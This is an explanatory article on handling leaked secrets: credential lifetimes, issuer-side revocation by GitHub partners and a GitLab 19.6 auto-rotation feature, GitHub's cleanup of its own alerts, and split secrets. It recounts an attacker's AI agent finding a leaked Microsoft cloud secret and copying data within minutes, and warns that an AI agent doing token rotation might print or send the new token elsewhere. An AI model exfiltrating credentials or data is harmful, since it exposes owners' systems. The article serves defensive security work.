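A short credential lifetime helps most with leaks that someone finds later, for instance in an old log, and less against an attacker who is already searching. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored article by GitGuardian, describes an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November. An attacker's AI agent searched GitHub, found a leaked secret for Microsoft's cloud, and began copying data five minutes after the search started. When some requests failed because they used the wrong interface version, the agent corrected them within about 28 seconds. A credential that lasted an hour could still have worked, although one with narrower permissions would have exposed less data.

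### Revoking leaked secrets quickly

Once a secret has leaked, the most useful response is to revoke it, and the issuing service can often do this faster than the owner. GitHub forwards keys it finds in public repositories to partners such as Mergify, a company that manages code merges. Mergify revokes its leaked keys and notifies their owners. False alarms matter less here than when a scanner is used to block leaks, because the issuer can check whether a string is one of its own keys and ignore it if not.

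Revoking a key can break the systems that depend on it, which is one reason owners delay. GitLab 19.6 introduced a beta feature that revokes a leaked GitLab access token and stores a replacement in GitLab's secrets manager. Because the replacement is already stored, an AI agent can then replace the old token in the code with the new token's name, without receiving the new value. A person reviews the change before it takes effect.

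GitLab's feature doesn't yet handle other companies' keys, and scripts outside GitLab's own automation stop working until someone gives them the new token. The new token has the same permissions and lifetime as the old one, so rotation doesn't fix a token that has too many permissions. A script receives the new token when it runs, so the reviewer should check that the agent's changes don't print it or send it elsewhere.

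Revocation also takes organisation. When GitHub first scanned its own repositories, it found more than 20,000 alerts. About 18,000 were in five repositories, and all of these were for inactive secrets, many of them fakes used for testing. Clearing the remainder took most of nine months, partly because some repositories had no clear owner who could replace a key. GitHub checked which secrets still worked before escalating alerts, and removed the secret values from reports before sharing the reports with other teams. Where possible, it revoked or replaced an exposed secret before considering whether to erase it from the repository's history.

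Splitting a secret slows revocation, because an issuer generally can't identify a key from a fragment. If a search for known secrets finds a fragment, the match shows which key to revoke. If an LLM finds it, a program or person first has to identify the key by joining the fragments or tracing where the code uses them.
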